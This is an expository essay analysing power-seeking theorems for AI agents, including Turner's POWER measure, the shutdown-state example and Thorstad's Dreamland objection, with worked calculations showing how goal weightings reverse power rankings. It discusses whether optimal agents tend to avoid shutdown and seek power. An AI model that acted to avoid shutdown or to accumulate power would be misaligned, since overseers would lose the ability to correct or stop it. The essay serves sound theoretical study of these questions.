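# When changing the weighting of goals reverses which position is more powerful

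## How two positions are compared for power

Power, in one common sense, is the ability to achieve many different goals. Money gives its owner power because it helps with most things a person might want to do, and being locked in a cell takes power away because it hinders most of them. But when one position is better for some goals and another is better for the rest, which one gives more power depends on how much weight each goal gets. Changing the weights can reverse the comparison even if neither position changes.

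The question of which position is more powerful arises mainly in arguments about artificial intelligence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the argument that AI systems with a wide variety of goals will seek power and disempower humanity in the process. The argument rests on a thesis called instrumental convergence. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulates it, some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the claim that these things are useful from the claim that agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, since fairness and the welfare of others matter too. Comparisons of power bear on the claim about usefulness. Even there, the claim that agents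 with most goals would seek power assumes that an observer can rank two situations by power without knowing the goals.

### Power as a capacity

Philosophers call this conception of power *dispositional*. A disposition is a property like fragility or solubility (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A glass is fragile before anybody strikes it. Similarly, a person with savings has power before spending any, including power to pursue goals they may never adopt. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) start from this view in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which develops a mathematical theory of power for artificial agents.

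Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes, though political theorists often use the word differently. Abizadeh's *The Grammar of Social Power* (2021) distinguishes this ability from power over other people and argues that not all social power reduces to power over others. Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* gives a simple version of the outcome-based sense, in which agents have power with respect to an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. That definition applies to one outcome at a time. It doesn't specify how to add up an agent's power over many outcomes, which is where the difficulty arises.

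The political scientist Robert Dahl met the same problem in *The Concept of Power* when comparing people's power over others. He could measure power over one person's single response by the change in its probability. If a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a professor's threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99 in 100, the professor's power in that respect is 0.98. It is harder to compare a professor who can almost certainly bring ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon with local police who can keep about half of the students who park nearby from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought that any answer would be arbitrary unless one first treated the two relationships as comparable, because no valid scale combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability. Weights on goals serve as such a scale,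 so any arbitrariness in the comparison moves into the choice of weights.

### A worked example

A *position* is the situation an agent is in, including its resources, abilities and available choices. A *goal* is a rule for scoring outcomes. Decision theorists write this rule as a utility function, which assigns a number to each final outcome. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, write it as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state the agent passes through. The *value of a position for a goal* is the best score the agent can expect to achieve from that position. When chance affects the outcome, this is the highest average score that any available plan gives.

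The word "can" in that definition needs care. Turner and colleagues point out that some course of action would lead the reader to pick a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win the lottery. They offer a variant of their measure that counts only the best plan the agent knows about. Counting knowledge among the abilities that make up a position serves the same purpose.

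A *weighting* gives each goal a share, and the shares sum to one. The shares can be probabilities, which suits an observer who does not know which goal an agent has, or degrees of importance, which suits someone who knows the goals and has a view about how much each should count. In both cases, a position's *general power* is the weighted average of its value for each goal.

Take two drivers. Goal 1 is to deliver a parcel to the coast tonight, and goal 2 is to deliver it to a village in the mountains. Position A is that of a driver with a fast lorry, who has a 0.9 chance of reaching the coast and a 0.2 chance of reaching the village. Position B is that of a driver with a small off-road van, whose chance is 0.6 either way. A successful delivery scores 1 and a failure 0, so the chances are also the values. Let *w* be the weight on goal 1, which leaves 1 − *w* for goal 2. Then:

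- general power of A = 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.7*w*
- general power of B = 0.6*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) = 0.6

Position A comes out ahead when 0.2 + 0.7*w* is greater than 0.6, which means when *w* is greater than 4/7, or about 0.571.

| Weight on goal 1 | General power of A | General power of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 4/7 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
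| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Moving from equal weights to a 70 per cent weight on the coast changes which driver has more power, though neither vehicle has changed. A *reversal* occurs when a change in the weighting alone changes which of two positions has more general power. The *reversal threshold* is the weight at which the two positions have equal general power, here 4/7.

Each value in the example assumes that the driver knows the destination before setting off and picks the best route for it. B can therefore have 0.6 for both goals, a total above 1, even though no single trip ends in two places. General power averages the results of separate attempts, each with its own best plan, so a weighting over goals is different from one agent's compromise between them. A driver who had to choose one route before learning the destination would do worse on average, as would a driver who wanted a bit of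 both.

The general formula for two goals follows in a couple of lines. Let *g* be A's lead over B on goal 1 and *h* be B's lead over A on goal 2, both positive. A's general power minus B's is *wg* − (1 − *w*)*h*. This equals zero when

*w** = *h* / (*g* + *h*).

In the example, *g* is 0.3 and *h* is 0.4, which gives 0.4/0.7, or 4/7 again. The threshold depends only on the leads, so if A scored 0.4 and 0.1 while B scored 0.1 and 0.5, both drivers would be much less capable but the threshold would still be 4/7. If the leads are equal, the threshold is one half. If B's lead on goal 2 is nine times A's lead on goal 1, A is more powerful only when goal 1 gets more than 90 per cent of the weight.

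With more than two goals, we can split them into a group that favours A and a group that favours B. The same formula holds as long as the relative weights within each group stay fixed. Here *g* and *h* are the average leads within the first and second groups, and *w* is the total weight on the group that favours A.

### When no threshold exists

Suppose a mechanic fits the lorry with better tyres, and its chance of reaching the village rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Position A now scores 0.9 and 0.7 against 0.6 and 0.6. Its advantage is 0.1 if all the weight is on goal 2, and 0.3 if all the weight is on goal 1. In between, the advantage follows a straight line, so it never reaches zero. With *h* now equal to −0.1, the formula gives a threshold of −0.5, which is not a possible weight.

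One position *dominates* another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for some. No weighting can rank the dominant position lower. The two tie only if the weighting puts all its weight on goals for which they are equally good.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a natural way for one position to dominate another. Call a probability distribution over final outcomes a lottery. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some further ones, then it is at least as good for every goal and strictly better for some. Free information is an example. An agent can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so it keeps every lottery it had and may gain new ones. Tarsney concedes, though, that real choices nearly always involve tradeoffs, with each action closing off something that another leaves open, and proves that no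 ranking of all positions can reliably predict choices without more information about the goals.

### The scale of a goal as a hidden weight

So far each delivery has been worth one point. If a delivery to the village is instead worth ten points and one to the coast is still worth one, position A's value for goal 2 becomes 2 and position B's becomes 6. B's lead on goal 2 grows from 0.4 to 4, and the threshold moves from 4/7 to 4/4.3, or about 0.93. At a weight of 0.7 on the coast, A was ahead by 0.69 to 0.60 on the old scale but is behind by 1.23 to 2.22 on the new one.

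Nobody touched the stated weights, but scoring goal 2 out of ten multiplied its influence by ten. Stated weights of one half each now work like weights of 1/11 and 10/11 on the old scale. (Adding a constant to every score on a goal is harmless, because both positions gain the same amount.)

Agents' behavior does not reveal the right scale for their utilities. A driver who cares only about the village prefers the van whether the scores are 0.2 and 0.6 or 2 and 6, and makes the same choices under risk on either scale. Tarsney confines all utilities to the range from 0 to 1 and notes that this loses no generality. That is right for predicting which option a given agent would choose, but in an average over agents or goals, choosing the range means deciding how much each one counts.

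A rule like "score every goal from 0 to 1" doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves open what earns a 1. In the original example, a delivery that was certain to succeed earned it. Suppose instead that the better of the two positions for each goal earns it. Then A scores 1 for the coast and 1/3 for the village, B scores 2/3 and 1, and the threshold moves to 2/3. At a weight of 0.6 on the coast, A has more general power under the original rule, but B has more under the new one. If a third driver joins with a helicopter that is certain to reach either place, that driver's position earns the 1 for both goals. The scores of A and B then return to their original values, and A again has more general power at the same weight. Adding an option that neither A nor B has can therefore change which of them counts as more powerful.

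### Higher average or more goals

People who ask which of two positions is more powerful may want to know which has the higher average value across goals, or which is better for a larger share of goals. These two questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ.

In the example of the two drivers, each position is better for one goal, so A is better for the larger share of goals by weight once goal 1 has more than half the weight. But A has the higher average only when goal 1 has more than 4/7. At a weight of 0.55, A is better for 55 per cent of the goals by weight and still has the lower average, 0.585 against 0.6. A count of goals ignores how large each lead is, so it also avoids the problem of scale. Multiplying all the scores on a goal by ten never changes which position does better on it. Counting still involves weights, because a simple count gives every goal equal weight,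 and the result depends on how one divides up the goals.

Alexander Turner, lead author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave a more striking example on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. A device can teleport its user anywhere on earth except one place, and an upgrade that takes one time step adds the missing place. The upgrade increases what the user can do, but for most destinations the user does better to leave at once.

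Suppose there are ten places, each the sole object of one goal, and each step of delay reduces the score by 5 per cent. A user who leaves now scores 1 for nine goals and 0 for the tenth, an average of 0.90 with equal weights. A user who waits one step for the upgrade scores 0.95 for all ten. Waiting has the higher average, although it is worse for nine of the ten goals. The ranking reverses when the tenth goal has less than 5 per cent of the weight, because waiting scores 0.95 more on that goal and 0.05 less on each of the others. At 3 per cent, leaving now has more general power, with an average of 0.97 against 0.95 for waiting.

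Tarsney compares positions by the share of goals that favor each. In that framework, a ranking of positions is instrumentally convergent, in the weakest sense, if an agent with randomly generated goals is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. Turner and colleagues instead define power by an average over goals, in a formal measure they call POWER, and separately consider how often an action is optimal. They prove that these two measures can rank actions differently. In one small environment, with rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, moving north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and moving north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. But moving north is optimal for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a detour.

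## A dead end that only a narrow goal favours

A position from which an agent can never do anything again seems most likely to have the least power. Turner and colleagues illustrate their theory with a small environment that contains such a position. The environment has eight states, or situations the agent can be in. The agent begins in a start state and must leave it on its first move. It can go left into one room, go right into another, or enter a shutdown state and stay there forever. The agent can't get from either room back to the start or into shutdown.

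Each room has an entrance, an upper state and a lower state. In the right room, the agent can stay in the upper or lower state for any number of steps, or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state, but from the upper state it must go back down on the next step. An agent in the lower right state therefore has slightly more choice than one in the lower left state, and both have more than an agent that has shut down.

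### The POWER formula

A goal in this environment is a reward function *R* over the eight states, and the agent collects a state's reward at every step it spends there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later: when γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it is one step away and 0.81 if it is two steps away. The POWER of a state *s* is then

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over goals of [*V**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

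The value of the position for that goal, *V**, is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. Averaging *V** over goals would already give general power as defined above, but Turner and colleagues make two corrections to that average.

They subtract *R*(*s*), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent has no control over being there. For example, a goal might give a reward of 1 in the start state and 0 everywhere else. An agent at the start has a value of 1 for this goal, even though it has to leave at once and can do nothing to promote the goal. Subtracting *R*(*s*) from that value gives 0.

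The fraction in front rescales the totals, which grow without limit as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9 and to 100 when γ is 0.99. After the subtraction, the first remaining reward is the next step's, which discounting has multiplied by γ. Dividing by γ undoes that, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the weights on all future steps sum to one. POWER is therefore an average reward per step, starting with the next step and weighting earlier steps more heavily, and it lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does.

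### Three positions with random goals

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent in shutdown collects that state's reward forever, and the average draw is 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. An agent in the lower right state can spend every future step in whichever of the two right-hand states has the higher reward. The larger of two draws averages 2/3, so the lower right state has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount factor.

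The lower left state takes more work. If the lower state has the higher reward, the agent stays put. If the upper state has the higher reward, the agent goes up on the first step, down on the second, up on the third, and so on. In both cases it collects the larger of the two rewards on odd-numbered steps, for an average of 2/3, and the lower state's reward on even-numbered steps, for an average of 1/2. Odd steps have a share of 1/(1 + γ) in the total and even steps have the remaining γ/(1 + γ), which gives

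POWER(lower left, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

At a discount factor of 0.9, this is 1.1167/1.9, or about 0.588. As one would expect, the lower right state ranks first at 0.667, the lower left second and shutdown last.

### Reversing the verdict

If all the weight is on the goal of being in the shutdown state, shutdown has a POWER of 1, the maximum, and both rooms have 0 because neither leads to shutdown. This goal is narrow because it scores 1 in shutdown and 0 in the other seven states. Turner and colleagues point this out and ask in what sense shutdown has less POWER than the lower right state.

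Few people would put all their weight on that goal, so the more useful question is how much weight it needs. Give it a weight of *e* and leave 1 − *e* for the random goals. Then:

- POWER of shutdown = *e* + (1 − *e*)/2
- POWER of the lower right state = 2(1 − *e*)/3

These are equal when *e* = (1 − *e*)/6, so *e* = 1/7, or about 0.143. The reversal threshold formula gives the same answer, because shutdown leads by 1 on its own goal and trails by 1/6 on the random ones, and (1/6)/(1 + 1/6) = 1/7. For the lower left state, the threshold is 1/(7 + 6γ), or about 0.081 at a discount factor of 0.9.

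| Weight on the shutdown goal | Shutdown | Lower left (γ = 0.9) | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 |
| 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.558 | 0.633 |
| 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.529 | 0.600 |
| 1/7 | 0.571 | 0.504 | 0.571 |
| 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.470 | 0.533 |

At a weight of 0.10, shutdown has already overtaken the left room but not the right one.

One might expect that an agent with many more options would be safe from this. Suppose a live agent can reach any of *n* states in one step and stay there, and that shutdown isn't among them. The chance that *n* random draws all fall below some number *x* is *x*ⁿ, and it follows that the largest draw averages *n*/(*n* + 1). The live agent's lead on random goals is *n*/(*n* + 1) − 1/2, or (*n* − 1)/(2(*n* + 1)). Shutdown's lead on its own goal is still 1. The threshold therefore satisfies

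*e*/(1 − *e*) = (*n* − 1) / (2(*n* + 1)), which gives *e* = (*n* − 1)/(3*n* + 1).

With two options this is 1/7 again. It rises with more options but never exceeds one third, because the live agent's lead on the random goals is always less than 1/2. The live agent can't average more than 1 on those goals, however many options it has, and an agent in shutdown averages 1/2 without doing anything, since its state is as likely as any other to have a high reward.

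The ceiling of one third assumes that the shutdown goal gives the shutdown state a reward of 1. If that reward were 1/2, the threshold would be 1/4 with two options and would approach one half as the number of options grew. The ceiling also depends on comparing averages rather than counting the goals that favour each position. When the live agent has two options, shutdown is the better position for a third of the random goals, those that give the shutdown state the highest reward of the three states. Shutdown is then better for more than half of all goals by weight if the shutdown goal has a weight of more than 1/4.

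| Options for the live agent | Its POWER with random goals | Weight at which shutdown has equal POWER | Weight at which shutdown is better for half of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.143 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.290 | 0.450 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.329 | 0.495 |

With a hundred options and a weight of 0.4 on the shutdown goal, shutdown has more POWER even though the live position is better for most goals.

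### A door to the shutdown state

All of these reversals require that the live agent cannot shut down later. The start state shows what happens when it can. An agent at the start can enter shutdown on its next step and collect exactly what an agent already there collects from then on. It can also do other things. So the start state dominates shutdown in POWER. (The subtraction of *R*(*s*) matters here. Without it, an agent already in shutdown would get credit for arriving one step earlier.)

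A slow exit helps almost as much. Suppose we add a corridor to the right room that lets an agent in the lower right state reach shutdown in two steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, that agent now scores 0.9 on the shutdown goal, and shutdown's lead falls from 1 to 0.1. Extra options can't reduce the agent's average on the random goals, so its lead on those goals is still at least 1/6. The threshold rises from 1/7 to at least (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/10) = 0.625.

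### Counting permutations

Turner and colleagues address the problem of sensitivity differently, without changing the environment. For any weighting, they consider every version of it that can be made by swapping which states get which rewards. They then count how many versions give one position more POWER and how many give the other more. They say that a position has more POWER for "most" weightings if, for every starting weighting, at least as many versions give it more POWER as give the other position more.

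Suppose the agent's goal is to be in one particular state out of eight. Only the goal of being in shutdown favours shutdown over the lower right state. Two goals favour the lower right state, because an agent there can stay where it is or go up. Neither position can satisfy the other five goals, so those produce ties.

The mixed weighting gives a more lopsided result. Suppose the shutdown goal has a weight of 0.2, which is above the threshold. Swapping rewards doesn't change the random part, which is the same for every state, so there are again eight versions, each with the 0.2 on a different state. Shutdown wins by 0.6 to 0.533 when its own state gets the extra weight, and loses in the other seven versions.

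At least as many weightings give more POWER to the lower right state as to shutdown. If a weighting gives shutdown more POWER, swapping the rewards of those two states in every goal produces a weighting that gives the lower right state more. After the swap, an agent in the lower right state can do at least as well by staying put as an agent in shutdown did before. An agent in shutdown now gets the lower right state's old reward, which is no more than an agent in the lower right state could get before. Each weighting that favors shutdown therefore has its own partner that favors the lower right state.

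The general theorem requires that one position's options contain a copy of the other's once we relabel the states. The right room contains a copy of the left, so at least as many goals favor the lower right state as the lower left. Of the eight goals that reward a single state, two favor each room. If a goal rewards two states instead, 11 of the 28 possible pairs favor the lower right state, nine favor the lower left, and eight are ties. Turner and colleagues also warn that irregular randomness in an environment can make exact copies hard to find, and that the counts compare only two positions at a time. The weightings that rank shutdown below the left room need not be the ones that rank the left room below the right, so most weightings may not agree with the whole ranking.

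### Whether the count is neutral

Comparing positions by counting permutations still involves choosing a weighting, because it gives each version of a goal equal weight, as a simple count of goals does. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some versions may be more likely than others in practice.

If the eight versions with a weight of 0.2 on a single state are equally likely, averaging them gives shutdown a POWER of 0.425 and the lower right state 0.583. If an observer instead thinks the version favoring shutdown is 90 per cent likely and divides the other 10 per cent equally among the remaining seven, the averages are 0.58 for shutdown and about 0.539 for the lower right state. That observer should rank shutdown higher, even though it has less POWER than the lower right state in seven of the eight versions.

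Giving every permutation the same probability always produces an overall weighting that treats all states alike. Under any such weighting, having two states to choose from is at least as good on average as having one. The count therefore relies on much the same decision as the original result for random goals, which is to treat states alike. It shows that the original result doesn't require the uniform distribution, but it can't show that a weighting with more than 1/7 on shutdown is mistaken.

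### Thorstad's objection

Turner and colleagues use the same method to draw conclusions about behavior. They prove, for instance, that at least as many permutations make it optimal to go right from the start as to go left. They also prove that agents maximizing their long-run average reward tend to avoid a shutdown state when other places to settle are available. Thorstad objects that permutations are "motivationally inert," meaning that we can't learn from them what a given agent will do.

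Thorstad's example is an agent that values the eight states at (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1). In order, these values are for shutdown, the start, the three states in the left room and the three in the right room, with each room's entrance listed first. This agent will shut itself down, since nothing else is worth 3. Swapping the first and last numbers gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and that agent would go right. Swapping the first number with one of the 2s can produce an agent that goes left.

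There are 1,680 ways to distribute those eight numbers among the states. The lower right state has more POWER than shutdown in 1,020 of them, shutdown has more in 470, and the two tie in the other 190. But the agent with the original values acts only on those values, so an observer who knows its goal should put all the weight on that goal. Shutdown then has a POWER of 3, and the lower right state has a POWER of 1.

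Perhaps the permutations are meant to describe agents that could easily have existed instead. If so, an agent that wants to shut down is lucky, because slightly different training would probably have given it other values. Thorstad doubts this too, and gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which Thorstad values at 1, and robbing her, valued at −100. Swapping those values gives a permutation, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but barely raises the chance that a person will grow up to prefer one. Similarly, an AI system that can learn about morality and has reasonably good training data may be unlikely to end up with permuted values, however many permutations there are.

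The natural reply is that the count describes an observer's ignorance about goals. Tarsney uses this idea to explain what it means for an agent's goals to be randomly generated. If we know nothing about what an agent wants, we have no reason to favor one outcome over another, so any assignment of utilities to outcomes should be exactly as likely as one that shuffles the same utilities among the outcomes. Under this rule, the shutdown goal can't have a weight of 1/7, because the goals of being in each of the other seven states would need the same weight, and the weights would total 8/7.

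I think this reply succeeds for an observer who really is ignorant, and it explains why the count is a reasonable starting point.

It has less force once the observer knows something. Thorstad argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, whereas the practical question is what will happen given those people's choices. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful kinds of power-seeking.

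A little knowledge about rewards can change the comparison a great deal. Suppose designers could ensure that the upper right state always has a reward of 0, while the other rewards remain random. An agent in the lower right state then gains nothing from being able to go up. Its POWER falls to 1/2, equal to shutdown's, so any extra weight on the shutdown goal makes shutdown the more powerful position. The threshold has dropped from 1/7 to zero without anyone designing the agent to seek shutdown. Assuming ignorance about rewards also requires choosing a list of states, and a different list can change the result, as in Thorstad's Dreamland, where a large network of states replaces the single shutdown state.

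### Turner's later reservations

In the original paper, Turner and colleagues cautioned that trained systems rarely behave optimally and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. Turner now goes much further and considers it a mistake to read the theorems as claims about what training will produce.

One reason is that the theorems treat a reward function as the agent's goal. In most modern reinforcement learning, Turner argues, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the system's internal parameters. A system trained with a reward function need not end up pursuing reward or whatever the function scores. If so, counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals that trained systems might have.

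Turner also came to agree with a critic who had argued that optimal behavior is the wrong thing to study. Turner had at first defended it as a useful first step, but later called not listening a serious error. The best possible policy in an environment as complicated as the real world would be absurdly complex, and no real system comes close to it. Turner's follow-up work relaxed the assumption of optimality, requiring only that changing some parameter, such as a goal, can change what the decision-maker chooses. This covers many more kinds of agent, but the results still depend on counting permutations of the parameter.

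The broadest of these reservations applies to counting itself. Training favors some functions heavily over others, so the number of functions with a property is a poor guide to how likely training is to produce one. Nearly all functions that fit a set of training examples perfectly give wrong answers on new examples, so a simple count would predict that neural networks can only memorize. But in one experiment, a network trained on 992 addition problems, out of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers, learned to add numbers it had not seen. Turner draws the same lesson for arguments that AI systems will turn out to be schemers because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, and includes the power-seeking papers among the irrelevant counting arguments.

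This affects the step from counting goals equally to making a forecast, which needs evidence about the goals that training actually produces. The proofs and the calculation that puts the threshold at 1/7 are unaffected. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about a narrower class of agents, those that plan by using their own utility function to compare outcomes.

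## The same dead end described in more detail

The seemingly neutral choice to give every state the same chance of a high reward makes the weight of each kind of outcome depend on how many states it covers. Thorstad illustrates this with an environment called Dreamland. It has the same two rooms as before, but a network of harmless internal states replaces the single shutdown state. In each of these states, the agent does something like counting sheep. It can move between any two of them in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland once it enters.

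An agent in Dreamland can no longer affect anything outside, so in the ordinary sense it is about as powerless as one that has shut down. But its POWER increases with the number of states in Dreamland. Suppose there are *k* states, the agent can also stay in any of them, and every state's reward is again an independent draw between 0 and 1. The agent can spend all its future steps in the best of the *k* states, so its POWER is *k*/(*k* + 1) at every discount factor. With one state, this is 1/2, the same as for ordinary shutdown. With two states, it is 2/3, the same as for the lower right state, and with three it is 3/4, which is higher.

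Something similar happens if each goal is to be in one particular state. The original environment has eight states, so with equal weights the goal of being shut down gets 12.5 per cent of the total. If three Dreamland states replace the shutdown state, there are ten states and Dreamland gets 30 per cent. With a hundred Dreamland states it gets 100/107, or about 93 per cent, even though nobody has decided that what happens there matters more.

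Counting permutations doesn't help. With three states, Dreamland contains a relabelled copy of the right room, so the theorem that favoured the right room over shutdown now favours Dreamland over the right room.

### How alike the states have to be

If all of Dreamland's states have the same reward, being able to choose among them is worth nothing, and POWER falls back to 1/2. There is a threshold in between. Let *q* be the weight on goals that give all of Dreamland's states one shared random reward, and 1 − *q* the weight on goals that give each state its own. The lower right state has a POWER of 2/3 for both groups of goals. Dreamland has

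*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*k*/(*k* + 1)

and the two are equal when *q* = 2(*k* − 2) / (3(*k* − 1)).

| States in Dreamland | POWER with separate rewards | Share of those goals for which Dreamland beats the lower right state | Weight on shared rewards at which the two tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 60% | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 83% | 0.593 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 98% | 0.660 |

The last column never reaches 2/3, so adding states cannot put Dreamland ahead if at least two thirds of the weight is on goals that treat Dreamland's states as the same.

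The rewards don't have to be identical for this to work. Suppose the shared reward averages 1/2 and each state's reward differs from it by at most 0.1. The best state's reward then averages at most 0.6, which is still below 2/3, even if Dreamland has a million states.

### Thorstad's dilemma

Thorstad uses Dreamland to pose a dilemma for anyone who infers from the theorems that AI systems will resist shutdown. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then the danger is easy to remedy, because designers could teach their systems about Dreamland, and a system that refused to shut down would go there instead.

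As with ordinary shutdown, the comparison changes if the agent can still enter Dreamland later. If an agent in the lower right state could enter any of three Dreamland states on its next step, its POWER would be 5/6, compared with 3/4 for an agent already in Dreamland.

A more basic problem is that an agent whose only goal is to produce steel gives every sheep-counting state a reward of 0, so adding more of them won't attract it. Thorstad's complaint that permutations are motivationally inert applies here too. This makes it harder to believe that most agents would go to Dreamland, but it doesn't undermine the dilemma, since Thorstad isn't recommending Dreamland as a safety measure.

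The alternative is to say that any sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply. But it relies on claims about what agents care about instead of on counting states, and Thorstad argues that most of Turner and colleagues' results are then no longer available. If the number of states in Dreamland is a poor guide to whether agents will enter it, then the fact that shutdown is a single state is also a poor guide to whether they will avoid it.

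How much this weakens the original argument depends on the right room. Once the agent values Dreamland's states alike, the lower right state again has more POWER, 2/3 compared with 1/2, but only because the upper and lower states still have independent rewards. If the agent valued those two alike as well, both positions would have a POWER of 1/2. A defender of the original result therefore needs a reason to think that goals distinguish more finely among the things a working agent can bring about than among Dreamland's states.

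A fairly good reason is that people mostly build AI systems to affect things outside those systems, so the goals they try to specify differ mainly in what they require of the outside world. But this is a claim about goals, and you can't establish it from a list of states.

### The unread blog

A commenter called Ofer raised a related problem with Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, in *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. They had been discussing a student who could go to college at once or take a gap year first. Ofer supposed that the student writes about every action in a blog that no one reads, and that the blog's contents are part of the state. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states. If the student has the same number of actions available at every step, the possibilities form an evenly branching tree. With independent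 random rewards, all the states the student could reach at a given time have equal POWER.

Suppose two students each choose between two actions today and again tomorrow, and only the final state matters. The first student is free, and each of the four possible sequences of actions leads to a different result. The second is locked in an empty room and can only whistle one of two tunes, which leaves no trace. Without blogs, the free student can get the best of four random rewards, which averages 4/5, while the locked-up student gets a single random reward, which averages 1/2. If both keep blogs, the locked-up student can also reach four final states, one for each sequence of tunes, and both students average 4/5.

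Turner replied that anyone who insists on "really weird modelling choices" can get strange results from POWER. Turner thought it sensible to check that a conclusion holds under plausible models, and said the theorems showed that most weightings give the same answer in obvious cases across a large range of changes. Ofer answered that the problem doesn't require a weird choice. If a state specifies the location of every atom, different sequences of actions always produce different states. In the example, the whistling would leave the air in the room slightly different.

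The agreement among weightings doesn't help with an evenly branching tree. Swapping the rewards of two equal branches turns every goal that favours one into a goal that favours the other, so the same number of permutations favour each branch. Ofer accepted, though, that for some problems, including many simple grid worlds, POWER with independent rewards may match the ordinary idea of power well.

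Turner gave a fuller answer in *MDPs are not subjective*. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for what happens next. When people train a system, they decide what information it receives and what actions it can take. Turner argues that these decisions, together with how the task behaves, determine the states.

Turner's example is the video game Pac-Man, in which touching a ghost can end the game. Turner grants that if the resulting "game over" state were really 5 googolplex different states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and rewards could distinguish them all, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately. But anyone can check that "game over" is not that many states for a system that sees the game's screens. Turner therefore accepts Thorstad's claim about Dreamland as a conditional, but denies that the condition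 holds in Pac-Man.

This makes the number of states a matter of fact once a particular system exists, but designers still choose which system to build, and their choices affect the comparison. If a program received only three signals, for the start, death and survival, then death and survival would be one state each and would have equal POWER. The power Pac-Man gains by avoiding the ghost could therefore differ between two programs that control it in the same maze.

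### What Turner and Ofer disagree about

They agree that with independent rewards, all branches of an evenly branching tree have equal POWER, but they disagree about whether the goals that produce this result should count.

If we add the blogs to the state description but keep the original goals, every version of a blog gets the same reward, because none of those goals depends on what anyone writes. The free student still averages 4/5 and the locked-up student still averages 1/2. The tie appears only when we also add goals that depend on the blogs' contents and then treat all the new states alike.

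Turner has a point about goals of that kind. A student who wants the blog to contain a certain sequence of tunes can arrange that just as well from the locked room, so such goals give no general reason to prefer being free. Ofer argues that an unread blog can't make a prisoner as powerful as a free person in the ordinary sense. POWER therefore needs a well-chosen weighting to match that sense. Ofer is more convincing on this question, because the two students' control over everything except their own records hasn't changed.

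Ordinary shutdown is less vulnerable than the student's situation. An agent that has shut down can't write a blog or whistle, so it has no further choices. Ofer accepts that the tree isn't evenly branching when an agent can lose its ability to influence its environment, however detailed the states are. Describing the atoms in a switched-off computer in more detail doesn't give the computer more options. Dreamland overtakes the right room because it gives the agent real choices among its states and the weighting counts those choices.

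### Goals that depend only on certain features

Turner later looked at how people specify goals. Nobody could choose a separate reward for each state in an environment with a trillion states, so in practice people reward features they can observe, such as the dots Pac-Man eats or a touchdown in football. Turner therefore considered goals that give each feature a weight and score a state by adding up the weights of its features.

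In one example, an agent can go left, where there are two places to settle, or right, where there are three. If each place has its own reward, the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the permutations of any goal favour going right. If rewards instead depend only on the shape marked on each place, with triangles on the left and circles and stars on the right, the guaranteed share rises to 2/3.

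The reason is how many copies of the smaller side fit into the larger one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove the relevant theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) restate it in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, where the strength of the guarantee depends on the number of suitable permutations. If the larger side contains *n* separate copies of the smaller, at least *n* times as many versions of a goal favour the larger side as favour the smaller, a share of at least *n*/(*n* + 1). Three places contain only one full copy of two places, with one left over, so *n* is 1, while two shapes contain two copies of one shape, so *n* is 2.

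The gap between the averages also widens. With independent uniform rewards for each place, a patient agent averages 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. With one such reward for each shape, it averages 1/2 on the left and 2/3 on the right. Merging places lowers both averages, but it lowers the left one more because all the places there have the same shape.

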